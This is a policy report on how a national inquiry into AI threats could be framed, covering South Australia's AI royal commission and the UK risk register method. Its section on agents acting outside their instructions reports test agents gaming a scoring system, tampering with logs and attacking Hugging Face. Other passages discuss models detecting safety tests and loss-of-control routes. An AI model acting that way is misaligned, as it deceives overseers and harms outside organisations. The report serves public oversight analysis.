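Ministers can get help drafting the terms of reference. According to the *Terms of Reference FAQs* of the Lampard Inquiry, which is examining deaths of mental health patients in Essex, the chair consulted the public and considered 61 responses before proposing terms to the minister. A similar consultation would be worth a few weeks' delay for an AI inquiry, because a hospital's IT manager, for example, may notice a question that ministers missed. British ministers can also amend the terms later, after consulting the chair, if they consider that the public interest requires it. That would help if a new kind of AI incident occurred halfway through the inquiry.

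### South Australia's mandate

The South Australian commission started work on 1 October 2026 and must report by 1 July 2027. Its chair, Iain Ross, is an economist and former judge who led Australia's workplace tribunal for more than a decade. The other commissioners are Christopher Manning, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and Kate Pounder, a former head of the Tech Council of Australia who has worked with OpenAI. The state expects to spend up to A$3 million, according to Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026).

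The government wanted policy proposals rather than a legal examination of past events. It had taken the same approach in royal commissions on early childhood education and domestic violence, according to the Government of South Australia's *Royal Commission to examine artificial intelligence*. The commission can nevertheless compel witnesses and documents, like other royal commissions in the state, and people who refuse risk a fine or prison (Law Handbook's *What is a royal commission?* sets out these powers). It has seven areas to examine, as summarised by Mondaq:

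- how AI could improve productivity, innovation and economic growth
- how the state can gain AI's social benefits while protecting people and society from its risks
- which laws and policies would encourage safe and responsible development and use of AI
- how AI affects jobs and workplaces, and how to soften those effects
- how schools, vocational training and universities should adapt
- how AI could simplify regulation for businesses
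- what opportunities and risks AI brings to public services, including health.

The commissioners must also consider AI's effects on trust, civic life and democracy, and the need for practical action in the short to medium term, according to The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026).

The government excluded matters that are mainly a federal responsibility, including national security, cyber security, financial market stability, critical national infrastructure, intellectual property and copyright. Data centres are also outside the commission's scope.

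This is a reasonable mandate for a state that runs schools and hospitals, but a poor one for studying threats. None of the seven areas deals with threats alone, and the exclusions remove many of the ways AI could harm a whole country. The premier's case for the commission was more alarming than its terms. According to Information Age's *South Australia announces AI royal commission*, Malinauskas said that people had never before had to deal with something smarter than themselves, and that its intelligence would increase "at warp speed" over the next two years. If he is right, some of the gravest consequences will concern national security, which the terms exclude.

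### Why the state drew the line there

Malinauskas justified a state inquiry by pointing out that Australian states provide many services separately from the federal government (Cyber Daily, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The federal government was also about to act on the national questions. It had announced an Office of AI in July and planned to introduce legislation in early 2027 (Information Age, *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*). Malinauskas presented the commission as a complement to that work (Maguire, *South Australia announces royal commission into AI*, 2026).

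There was probably a legal reason for caution too. In 2018 another South Australian royal commission, on the management of the Murray-Darling river system, summoned federal officials to explain how they had set a target for returning water to the rivers. The federal government challenged the summonses in the High Court. According to the High Court of Australia's *The Commonwealth of Australia & Anor v. Commissioner Bret Walker SC & Anor* (2018), the judges would have had to decide whether the state's law authorised such summonses and, if so, whether the constitution allowed them. They never ruled, because the commission stopped trying to question the officials and the federal government dropped the case. Two years later the federal government again resisted when an inquiry in New South Wales summoned a federal official over the Ruby Princess, a cruise ship with an outbreak of Covid-19.

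Australian courts let a state inquire into events beyond its borders if the inquiry serves a purpose of state government. South Australia could therefore have asked its commission to examine how AI-assisted attacks threaten the state's hospitals, although it might not have been able to compel the federal cyber security agency to answer questions.

Even so, the exclusion makes it unclear whether the commission can examine an AI agent that breaks into a state hospital's server, although it can examine an AI model that drafts the hospital's discharge letters. The exclusion covers matters *primarily* within federal responsibility, and a state hospital's own defences arguably are not. The commissioners should publicly clarify whether they can examine such attacks before hospitals decide what evidence to submit.

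The division of powers explains the omission of data centres less well, because states would keep responsibility for local planning and approvals under the federal government's proposed national standards for large centres, according to Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026). The state's announcement in August had listed AI infrastructure, energy and water among the likely topics, and residents of Tailem Bend, a South Australian town, had raised concerns about large data centre proposals. Malinauskas called data centres "simply an infrastructure play" and said that the main issue was how society uses AI, according to InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026). That judgement about priorities is contestable, since a data centre can also be a target for attack.

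### What a national inquiry would have to add

A national inquiry would need to cover the excluded subjects and have the means to investigate them. Australia's Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion is a useful model. The federal government set it up after a terrorist attack at Bondi Beach killed 15 people in December 2025. In the *South Australia Letters Patent* (2026), the state's governor then gave the same commissioner, Virginia Bell, a matching state appointment, with authority to combine the two inquiries. An AI inquiry set up this way could question federal agencies under federal law and state hospitals under state law, and so avoid a repeat of the Murray-Darling dispute.

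Bell's terms also cover how well intelligence and police agencies performed, whether they had adequate powers, and whether anything prevented them from sharing information. Bell has to consider arrangements with the heads of the intelligence agencies for obtaining, storing, using and returning their material. Another clause lets Bell leave out anything that a different inquiry or a court case is already dealing with adequately. An AI inquiry would need the same clause because so many committees are taking evidence on the subject.

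The federal government allocated A$131.1 million in connection with Bell's commission, including A$91.2 million for the commission itself, according to Senate testimony published by Scarr in *Senate Speech*. The A$91.2 million is about 30 times South Australia's budget for AI. It includes counselling and security, which an AI inquiry might need less of, but an AI inquiry would have to pay for technical staff and secure computers. The Murray-Darling commission, a state inquiry with one commissioner, had a budget of A$8.5 million.

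### Threats alone, or benefits too

Governments tend to ask about AI's benefits and risks together. The Parliament of Australia's *Terms of reference* required an earlier Senate committee to examine the opportunities of adopting AI alongside harms such as bias and error. Victoria gave its review of AI to the state's Commissioner for Economic Growth, according to the Victorian Government's *Review of artificial intelligence use in Victoria*. Sweden's AI Commission had to both promote AI and make it safe.

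There is a good argument for including AI's benefits in the terms of reference. Anton van den Hengel, chief scientist at the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, says a country that makes life hard for AI companies loses control because it ends up importing other people's AI. An inquiry that did not hear this argument could recommend rules without knowing their drawbacks.

The main argument against covering AI's benefits is that it would take up the inquiry's time. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said that South Australia's commission would need "very carefully crafted terms of reference" to produce focused recommendations quickly, according to Syron's *Australia is getting its first major inquiry into AI*. Hearings on how AI can help wineries would leave less time for hearings on biological weapons. Companies and economic ministries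 also have good reason to study the benefits without an inquiry.

A threat inquiry should probably consider AI's benefits only when it compares mitigation measures, counting any lost benefits as a drawback of each measure. Van den Hengel's argument would then apply to particular rules. For example, requiring a licence for every new model might drive a developer out of the country, but requiring reports of serious incidents within three days is unlikely to.

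### Present harms or future capabilities

A mandate limited to present harms would produce better-supported findings, because these harms leave evidence such as logs, victims and invoices. It would also address the complaint that distant catastrophes distract politicians from people who are already suffering. South Australia tended towards this approach when it stressed action in the short to medium term.

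Some defences take years to build, so a government that waits until a dangerous capability appears to start training inspectors or replacing hospital servers will finish too late. Present and future threats also often exploit the same vulnerability, so an inquiry does not always have to choose between them. For example, an old server that a criminal can break into now would also let in a more capable agent later.

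If the terms of reference cover future threats, the drafters can define them by capability rather than by a date such as 2030. For example, they could ask what the country would need in place before an AI agent could copy itself to new computers faster than engineers could shut it down. The answer would be useful whether that happened in one year or in six. The question would also direct the inquiry towards warning signs that an AI safety institute could test for. Such questions are harder to write, and the minister would need technical advice before the inquiry began.

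### Civilian uses alone, or military and intelligence uses as well

An inquiry limited to civilian AI could do nearly all its work in public. But it would miss much of the evidence about hostile states, because intelligence agencies hold it, and it would ignore the risk that the country's own military AI causes a disaster.

Including these subjects would make the inquiry less open. Bell's terms treat information from a foreign government as sensitive if that government does not consent to its publication. In a country that relies on its allies' intelligence, an inquiry with similar terms would therefore hear some of its best evidence on AI in private, and the public would have to trust conclusions it could not check.

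Hearing the evidence in private still seems better than not hearing it. Australia's federal AI committee has national security in its mandate, as Webb and colleagues note. For the armed forces' own systems, it would be enough to ask who tests them, who can switch them off and who investigates when they fail, without examining particular weapons or operations. If parliament already has a strong intelligence committee, that committee could do this part of the work, as long as someone then combined its findings with the inquiry's.

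### The objection from delay

The day after Malinauskas announced the commission, Kate Chaney, an independent federal MP, called a royal commission "very slow" and argued for a standing parliamentary committee. The dates support her, because the federal government plans to introduce national AI legislation months before the commission reports.

The state's opposition leader, Ashton Hurn, added that a parliamentary committee had already studied AI and made 15 recommendations, and asked how many the government had carried out. Malinauskas replied that A$3 million was "chicken feed" compared with the cost of failing to think AI through. That may be true, but it does not answer Hurn's question. A government that has not acted on its last inquiry's advice should explain why before it commissions another inquiry.

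The objection is that governments will put off decisions until an inquiry reports, and that the report will then be out of date. South Australia addressed the first concern by stating that no state regulation or policy on AI would wait for the commission. This is the right commitment, but it is hard to check. Nobody outside the government knows which rules it would otherwise have made, and an official drafting a policy on AI in schools has a reason to hold it back until July. A more convincing promise would name the measures already under way and give a date for each.

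Interim advice helps with both problems. Bell had to deliver an interim report on the Bondi attack and anything else that needed urgent action by 30 April 2026, 14 weeks after the South Australian appointment. The federal AI committee wrote to the prime minister on 12 October, and four weeks later, according to Piper Alderman, the Australian government announced mandatory safety requirements for frontier AI companies. The government had been planning AI legislation since July, so the letter may not have changed much, but the committee gave its advice in time. South Australia's announcements gave a date only for a final report.

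An inquiry can also divide its work into short modules and publish each one when it is ready. For example, it could publish a report on hospital networks before finishing a chapter on loss of control over AI. A later module might contradict an earlier one after the government has acted on the earlier one, so the chair should be free to correct published findings.

Each recommendation needs a review date and a named body to carry out the review, because even a report produced in modules will become outdated after the inquiry closes. Malinauskas conceded that the commission "won't necessarily" prescribe policies for individual AI models, and hoped that it could design a lasting framework instead. A rule that developers must let independent experts test their most capable models can outlast many generations of AI, while one that lists the dangerous models by name would need a review within months.

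A timetable can also be too short. The Murray-Darling commission dropped its attempt to question federal officials after the state refused to extend its deadline. Some of those officials were whistleblowers who wanted to give evidence but would do so only if compelled, according to The New Daily's *Murray-Darling High Court challenge dropped; commission won’t cross-examine bureaucrats* (2018). The commission also had to finish writing two months before its report was due, to allow for printing. If the AI commission needs as long, it will have only seven of its nine months to investigate and write. The state's domestic violence commission, which also cost about A$3 million, had a narrower subject and ran for more than a year, but still needed an extension because so many people wanted to take part, according to EIN Presswire's *Royal Commission into Domestic, Family and Sexual Violence to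 deliver findings* (2025).

A fixed deadline is still worth having. The terms should extend it only if a company or an agency challenges a summons in court, and then only for that part of the inquiry and by the time the case takes. Witnesses would then gain nothing by using court challenges to delay the inquiry.

### Model terms for a national inquiry

The ten questions below are the author's own examples, and no government has adopted them. They are written for an inquiry that can compel evidence and hear secret evidence in private.

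1. What happened in the most serious AI incidents that have affected the country, and when did companies and officials know? This gives the inquiry facts to work from, and in Britain it would help to satisfy the legal requirement for "particular events".
2. Which AI threats could cause serious harm to the country, and how likely and how severe is each? Without an order of priority, the inquiry would spend its time on whichever threat was in the news.
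3. Which weaknesses in hospitals, power networks, banks and government systems would let those threats cause harm? A country can fix its own weaknesses without the cooperation of foreign developers.
4. Which new AI capabilities would make the threats much worse, and what signs would show that they were close? The answer does not depend on anyone's forecast of a date.
5. What do the intelligence agencies know about how hostile states and criminals use AI, and does it reach the people who need it? A warning that never leaves the agency cannot protect a hospital.
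6. Who tests the AI systems that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use, and who can stop them? This covers accidents without exposing operations.
7. How far does the country depend on foreign AI models, and what would it do if it lost access? American export controls, for example, could cut Australian users off from a model with little or no recourse, according to Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future*.
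8. Which laws, powers and public bodies already deal with each threat, and which earlier recommendations has the government not carried out? The inquiry might find that enforcing an old law would work better than passing a new one. This is also Hurn's question.
9. Which measures would reduce the most serious threats, and what would each cost, including any benefits of AI that people would lose? Here the inquiry would hear from companies, hospitals and others who use AI and would have to live with the rules.
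10. Who should carry out each measure, by what date, and who should review it afterwards? A recommendation addressed to nobody in particular is easy to ignore.

The inquiry could run for 12 months. After three months, it would publish what it had learned about the incidents, along with any weaknesses that owners had already repaired. It would report unrepaired weaknesses privately to whoever could fix them. After seven months, it would report on the threats, the warning signs and the gaps in the law. The final report would cover the measures, with their costs and review dates. If a government could afford only South Australia's A$3 million, it would do better to ask only the first, third and eighth questions than to attempt all ten with a few staff.

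## The threats a national inquiry would have to cover

An inquiry that has to judge which AI threats could seriously harm the country should start with seven: cyberattacks that use AI, help with biological and chemical weapons, AI agents that act outside their instructions, loss of control over more capable systems, manipulation of public information, dependence on foreign models and computing, and harm to rights and livelihoods on a national scale. These threats overlap. For example, the November cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions also threatened the livelihoods of people waiting for benefits. The evidence is much better for some threats than for others, so an inquiry should examine each one separately before scoring them on a common scale.

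### The international evidence

Much of the groundwork already exists. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do and what could go wrong. More than 100 experts worked on it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel that included nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire (2026). The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members are to summarise the evidence every year, also without prescribing policy.

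An inquiry can use this work instead of spending its first months learning what a language model is. But the evidence goes out of date quickly. One of the main cyber security findings in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) was that AI agents had reached the top 5 per cent in hacking competitions. By December, AI models were breaking into a network that security specialists had hardened against attack.

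International experts cannot know which hospitals run out-of-date servers, which government services would stop if an American company withdrew its model, or which minister could order a data centre to shut down. A national inquiry has to find these things out itself.

### AI-enabled cyberattack

In a typical serious attack, the intruder gets into one computer, steals passwords, uses them to reach more important machines, and eventually gains control of the whole network. The intruder can then copy the data or lock everyone out. AI makes each step faster and cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to increase the speed and scale of attacks more than it changes what attackers want (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

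Most of the vulnerabilities are old. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, 80 of them nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with a flaw in software exposed to the internet, a deceptive message, a misused account or a remote-access service, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*.

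The strongest evidence of what AI can now do without human help comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI). In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network with weak defences. The model completed a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours, and reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

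AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it was meant to test whether models could find a way through a network with no deliberately planted weakness. An American security company helped build it and the NCSC helped review its design. The network belonged to a fictional research company and had separate systems of accounts for its offices, administrators and laboratory. Each model started on a connected computer without a password and had to obtain the credentials of the laboratory's chief administrator.

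AISI published the results on 1 December. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that a technical fault did not cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

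Several features of the test made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and one standard protection for stored passwords was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first, though real attackers often get that far with a stolen password. The lack of defenders matters more than the setup error, because 15 hours is a long time to go unnoticed on a monitored network. An inquiry should ask how many hospitals have someone monitoring their networks at night.

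Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

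It is less clear when criminals will have the same capability without a company's safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models during 2027, because they have recently trailed the best closed models by four to six months. But when AISI measured a similar gap earlier in the year, it warned that the gap did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the latest jumps in ability. An inquiry should plan around 2027 but not treat it as a firm forecast.

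Encryption is a separate weakness that no hospital can fix alone. In early December, the US National Security Agency said that discoveries by frontier AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to the systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. An inquiry would need to establish which national systems use the encryption at risk and how long it would take to replace.

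### Help with biological and chemical weapons

Someone who wants to cause an epidemic needs information, materials and practical skill. The fear is that an AI model could tutor them in the practical skill, which used to take years of training. Such a person would also exploit weaknesses that have little to do with AI, such as companies that sell synthetic DNA without checking the customer, or hospitals that are slow to recognise an unusual disease.

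The best public test of the tutoring idea is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. They produced a virus that is not known to cause disease.

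Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong materials for a DNA assembly task.

This is reassuring, but less so than the headline result suggests. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The results are evidence against a very large effect, but they are compatible with a moderate one.

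The trial tested mid-2025 models, which are now well behind the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. They also point out that experts can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so a trained biologist with bad intentions might gain more than a novice. But the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. An inquiry should ask for the trial to be repeated with current models and a second group who have some training.

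Specialised models that design proteins or other biological molecules raise a different concern, because they could help experts make something new. According to Fattahi, the International AI Safety Report found that 23 per cent of high-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse. Developers can leave dangerous data out of a model's training. In October, AISI found that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

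The trial did not cover chemical weapons, where obtaining ingredients and handling them safely are larger obstacles than growing cells. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said on 5 December that the agency was tracking the risk that rogue actors would use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons. Metreweli gave no examples in public, so an inquiry would have to ask for the evidence in a closed hearing.

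### AI agents acting outside their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI was running its agents through a cyber security test called ExploitGym, in which they were meant to work in isolation. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that nobody had told them to carry out.

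These figures come from an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and Greenblatt, a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI (beSpacific, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

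OpenAI first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. If so, locking away the answers would not be enough to prevent another attack. Seven per cent of the transcripts that METR examined were fake, so an inquiry that simply asked a company for its logs could be misled even if the company was honest.

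OpenAI set the conditions of METR's access. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader called those conditions extremely restrictive and argued for the kind of access American transport accident investigators get. METR's account is valuable, but an inquiry with legal powers could demand records a company would not volunteer.

Other organisations have had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised the infrastructure of three organisations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner that had left the models connected to the internet, rather than a deliberate escape. AISI disclosed that some agents acted against real people and organisations during an exercise that compared seven models over 122 runs.

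None of these incidents caused a national emergency, and a sceptic could reasonably call them failures of ordinary computer security. OpenAI should have isolated its agents, and other organisations should not have left passwords exposed on the internet where those agents could use them. But the hospital in the earlier example would suffer the same damage whether or not a criminal directed the agent. The Medicare portal incident in Australia also shows that a country can be affected without hosting the developer.

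### Loss of control over more capable systems

OpenAI eventually stopped its agents. In a loss of control, people could not readily stop an AI system. One route to this begins when a company uses AI to build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Each model helps design the next, and the work moves too quickly for people to check. A model with a dangerous tendency passes its safety tests, and businesses and governments come to depend on it. By the time anyone notices the problem, the model may have copied itself to other computers, or switching it off may also shut down the payments system.

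People have limited ability to test and supervise AI. Some models have learned to tell a safety test from ordinary use, according to Fattahi's summary of the International AI Safety Report. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

AISI's directors raised the danger with the government on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the government published the next day. AISI is concerned about the lack of reliable evidence that current safety methods will work on much more powerful systems, and about the pace of progress. The length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate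 without human control, Burnham warns*.

Some sceptics, including Aidan Gomez of Cohere, complain of false precision. That complaint applies to the estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction within a decade. Others suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful before selling shares. AISI has no product to sell, so this suspicion does not explain its warning, although a government institute can also gain money and influence from alarm.

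The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more substantial argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect organisations to adopt powerful AI slowly, and think that familiar methods such as monitoring, restricted permissions and fail-safes can keep it under control. The July break-in is evidence against the second claim, because those methods failed at one of the world's leading AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the company applied them badly. The disagreement is largely about whether security will improve as fast as the models do. An inquiry can gather evidence on that, for example by asking each developer how long it took to notice each of its last ten incidents and then to stop the agents.

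The inquiry should also ask who in the country has the legal power to order an AI system shut down. Guidance for British regulators treats the ability to interrupt an AI system as vital, but the international principles on loss of control that the UK has signed are not law, according to the House of Lords Library. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both address loss of control.

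### Manipulation of public information

A foreign government, political party or fraudster can use AI to hold thousands of persuasive conversations at once, each adapted to the listener. The company that runs a popular chatbot could also shift opinion, perhaps unintentionally, by changing how the chatbot answers political questions. In both cases, the influence would depend on people's trust in fluent answers and the difficulty of seeing what anyone else has been told.

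In experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, published in *Science* in December 2025, AISI's researchers tested whether AI models could change people's political opinions. Participants reported their opinions before and after discussing political issues with one of 19 models. The models could change people's minds, and were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and evidence. But the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

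However, participants were paid to have those conversations, and many voters would end the chat. Another AISI study found that about 13 per cent of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information about their choice in the week before the 2024 general election. In its experiments, chatbots improved people's political knowledge about as much as an internet search did. An inquiry that looked only at the persuasion study would miss this benefit.

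AI can also cause slower harm without anyone using it to manipulate people. The International AI Safety Report found early signs that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking and makes people accept its answers without enough scrutiny, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. It would be hard to prove that this had harmed a country. Election interference is a better subject for an inquiry, because investigators can look for accounts, payments and messages. They would also have to study the languages and media that people in the country use, and find out whether the electoral authorities can obtain records from a foreign chatbot company.

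### Dependence on foreign models and computing

A hospital that uses an American model to write its discharge letters could lose access to it. The developer might withdraw the model or raise the price beyond the hospital's budget, a foreign government might restrict exports, or a distant data centre might fail. The damage would be greatest if many hospitals, banks and ministries relied on the same supplier and their staff no longer knew how to work without it.

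There is less public evidence on this threat than on cyberattacks, and no experiment shows how a country would cope with suddenly losing a major AI model. But Britain has seen how little say it has over access. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The government replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements can be true, since AISI depends on companies to let it test their models.

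Open-weight models offer some protection, because a foreign company cannot take back a model that a country has downloaded. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both come from Chinese developers, so a government would still have to check them for hidden flaws. It would also need enough computers to run them.

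Experts disagree about whether a country should build its own frontier models, which is extremely expensive, or buy from several suppliers. An inquiry can make progress without settling this. It could ask ministries and essential services to list the foreign AI models they use, then have a few of these organisations work without those models for a day. This would probably reveal some uses of AI missing from the lists.

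### Harm to rights and livelihoods

A faulty automated system can treat everyone in the country who claims a benefit unfairly, whereas a prejudiced official can do this to hundreds of people. Such harm usually comes from the government or a large company, without hostile intent. It spreads when people cannot find out how a decision was made or get a human to change it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good example, although it used a simple calculation rather than AI. From 2015, the government assumed that welfare claimants had earned their annual income evenly across every fortnight. It wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people, and a royal commission later examined how officials had let this happen. The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and used a risk-scoring system that took account of nationality.

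A British inquiry could not rely on AISI alone for evidence on this subject. In 2025, the government announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the decision in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The inquiry would also need to hear from claimants, equality regulators and the officials who buy the software, and could start with the evidence the Joint Committee on Human Rights has collected.

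The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. According to heise, the International AI Safety Report found early signs that total employment might not fall, but that demand for entry-level workers in creative professions was already declining. Researchers disagree about how large the effects on employment will be. A threat inquiry should probably consider job losses only if they could come fast enough to overwhelm unemployment benefits or public finances. Slower changes matter too, but a labour ministry can study them without an inquiry's power to summon witnesses.

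### Host countries and user countries

All seven threats can reach a country whether or not it has frontier developers. As Metreweli said, "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere." But having frontier developers affects what a country can find out about the threats and what it can do about them.

The United States hosts OpenAI and Anthropic, so Congress could give an inquiry power to question their engineers, inspect how they isolate agents and demand their internal test results. The country also has more to protect, including the models, which foreign spies may try to steal. But a government that hosts developers may still study them poorly. The American counterpart of AISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A host government may also not want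 to hear bad news about companies that bring investment and influence.

Australia mainly uses AI models developed abroad. An Australian inquiry can summon a developer's local staff, but they may know little about how the company tests its models. The inquiry has full access to the country's hospitals, banks and ministries, where many of the vulnerabilities are. It can also consider what to require of companies that want to sell in Australia. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, has proposed that Britain make transparency a condition of operating in the country. A large market could probably insist on this, but a small one would risk losing access to the models, which is one of the threats the inquiry would have to cover.

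Britain falls between the two. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and AISI can test many leading models, but most frontier developers are based elsewhere. A British inquiry would have to ask questions from both columns.

| Threat | What a host country's inquiry should ask | What a user country's inquiry should ask |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattack | How do developers stop criminals from using their models? | Which essential networks could a current model break into? |
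| Biological and chemical weapons | What do developers' unpublished tests show? | Who checks orders for synthetic DNA, and how quickly would hospitals notice an outbreak? |
| Agents acting outside their instructions | How well do developers isolate and monitor agents under test? | Would a foreign developer have to report an intrusion, and to whom? |
| Loss of control | Who can order a developer to stop training or running a model? | Which local data centres and services could the government disconnect? |
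| Manipulation of public information | Who can change how a chatbot answers political questions? | Can electoral authorities obtain records from a foreign company? |
| Dependence | Which allies would export restrictions harm? | Which services would fail without a foreign model? |
| Rights and livelihoods | What do developers tell customers about known errors? | Where do public bodies use AI to make decisions, and how can people appeal? |

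## Rating AI threats with national risk assessment methods

An inquiry that examined all seven threats would still have to decide which ones deserve money and attention first. Governments already use national risk assessments to compare dangers as different as floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks on one scale. Britain has published much of its method, and Australian researchers have tried it on AI.

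### How the British method works

The British government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The current edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and has 95 entries. Each risk has a department or agency that is responsible for it and rates it, and a panel of experts challenges the rating.

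The owner begins with a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Every risk needs one because the government could otherwise compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another, as officials explained in a method paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence. The scenario should rest on intelligence, data or precedent. In an invented scenario for the hospital break-in, a criminal group uses an AI agent to attack 20 hospitals that run the same patient-records software. The hospitals work on paper for two weeks, 60 patients die after delays to their treatment, and the attack costs £400 million.

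The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The owner can use records and models for a flood, but for an attack weighs what the attackers want and can do against how vulnerable their targets are.

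Next, the owner scores the impact from 0 to 5 on seven scales: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The hospital scenario might get 3 for human welfare, 4 for essential services, 3 for the economy, 2 each for behaviour and security, 1 for international order and 0 for the environment. Under the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences drive the overall score, so the result should be closer to 4. A simple average would be 2.1, which would make the scenario sound minor.

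The table shows the current likelihood bands beside the example impact bands for deaths and cost from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025).

| Score | Chance of the scenario within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
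| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The owner also states how much confidence to place in the scores, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the scores and any outside events that could change them. Finally, the government plots the risk as a dot on a matrix of likelihood against impact. In the detailed entries, lines extending from the dot show the uncertainty.

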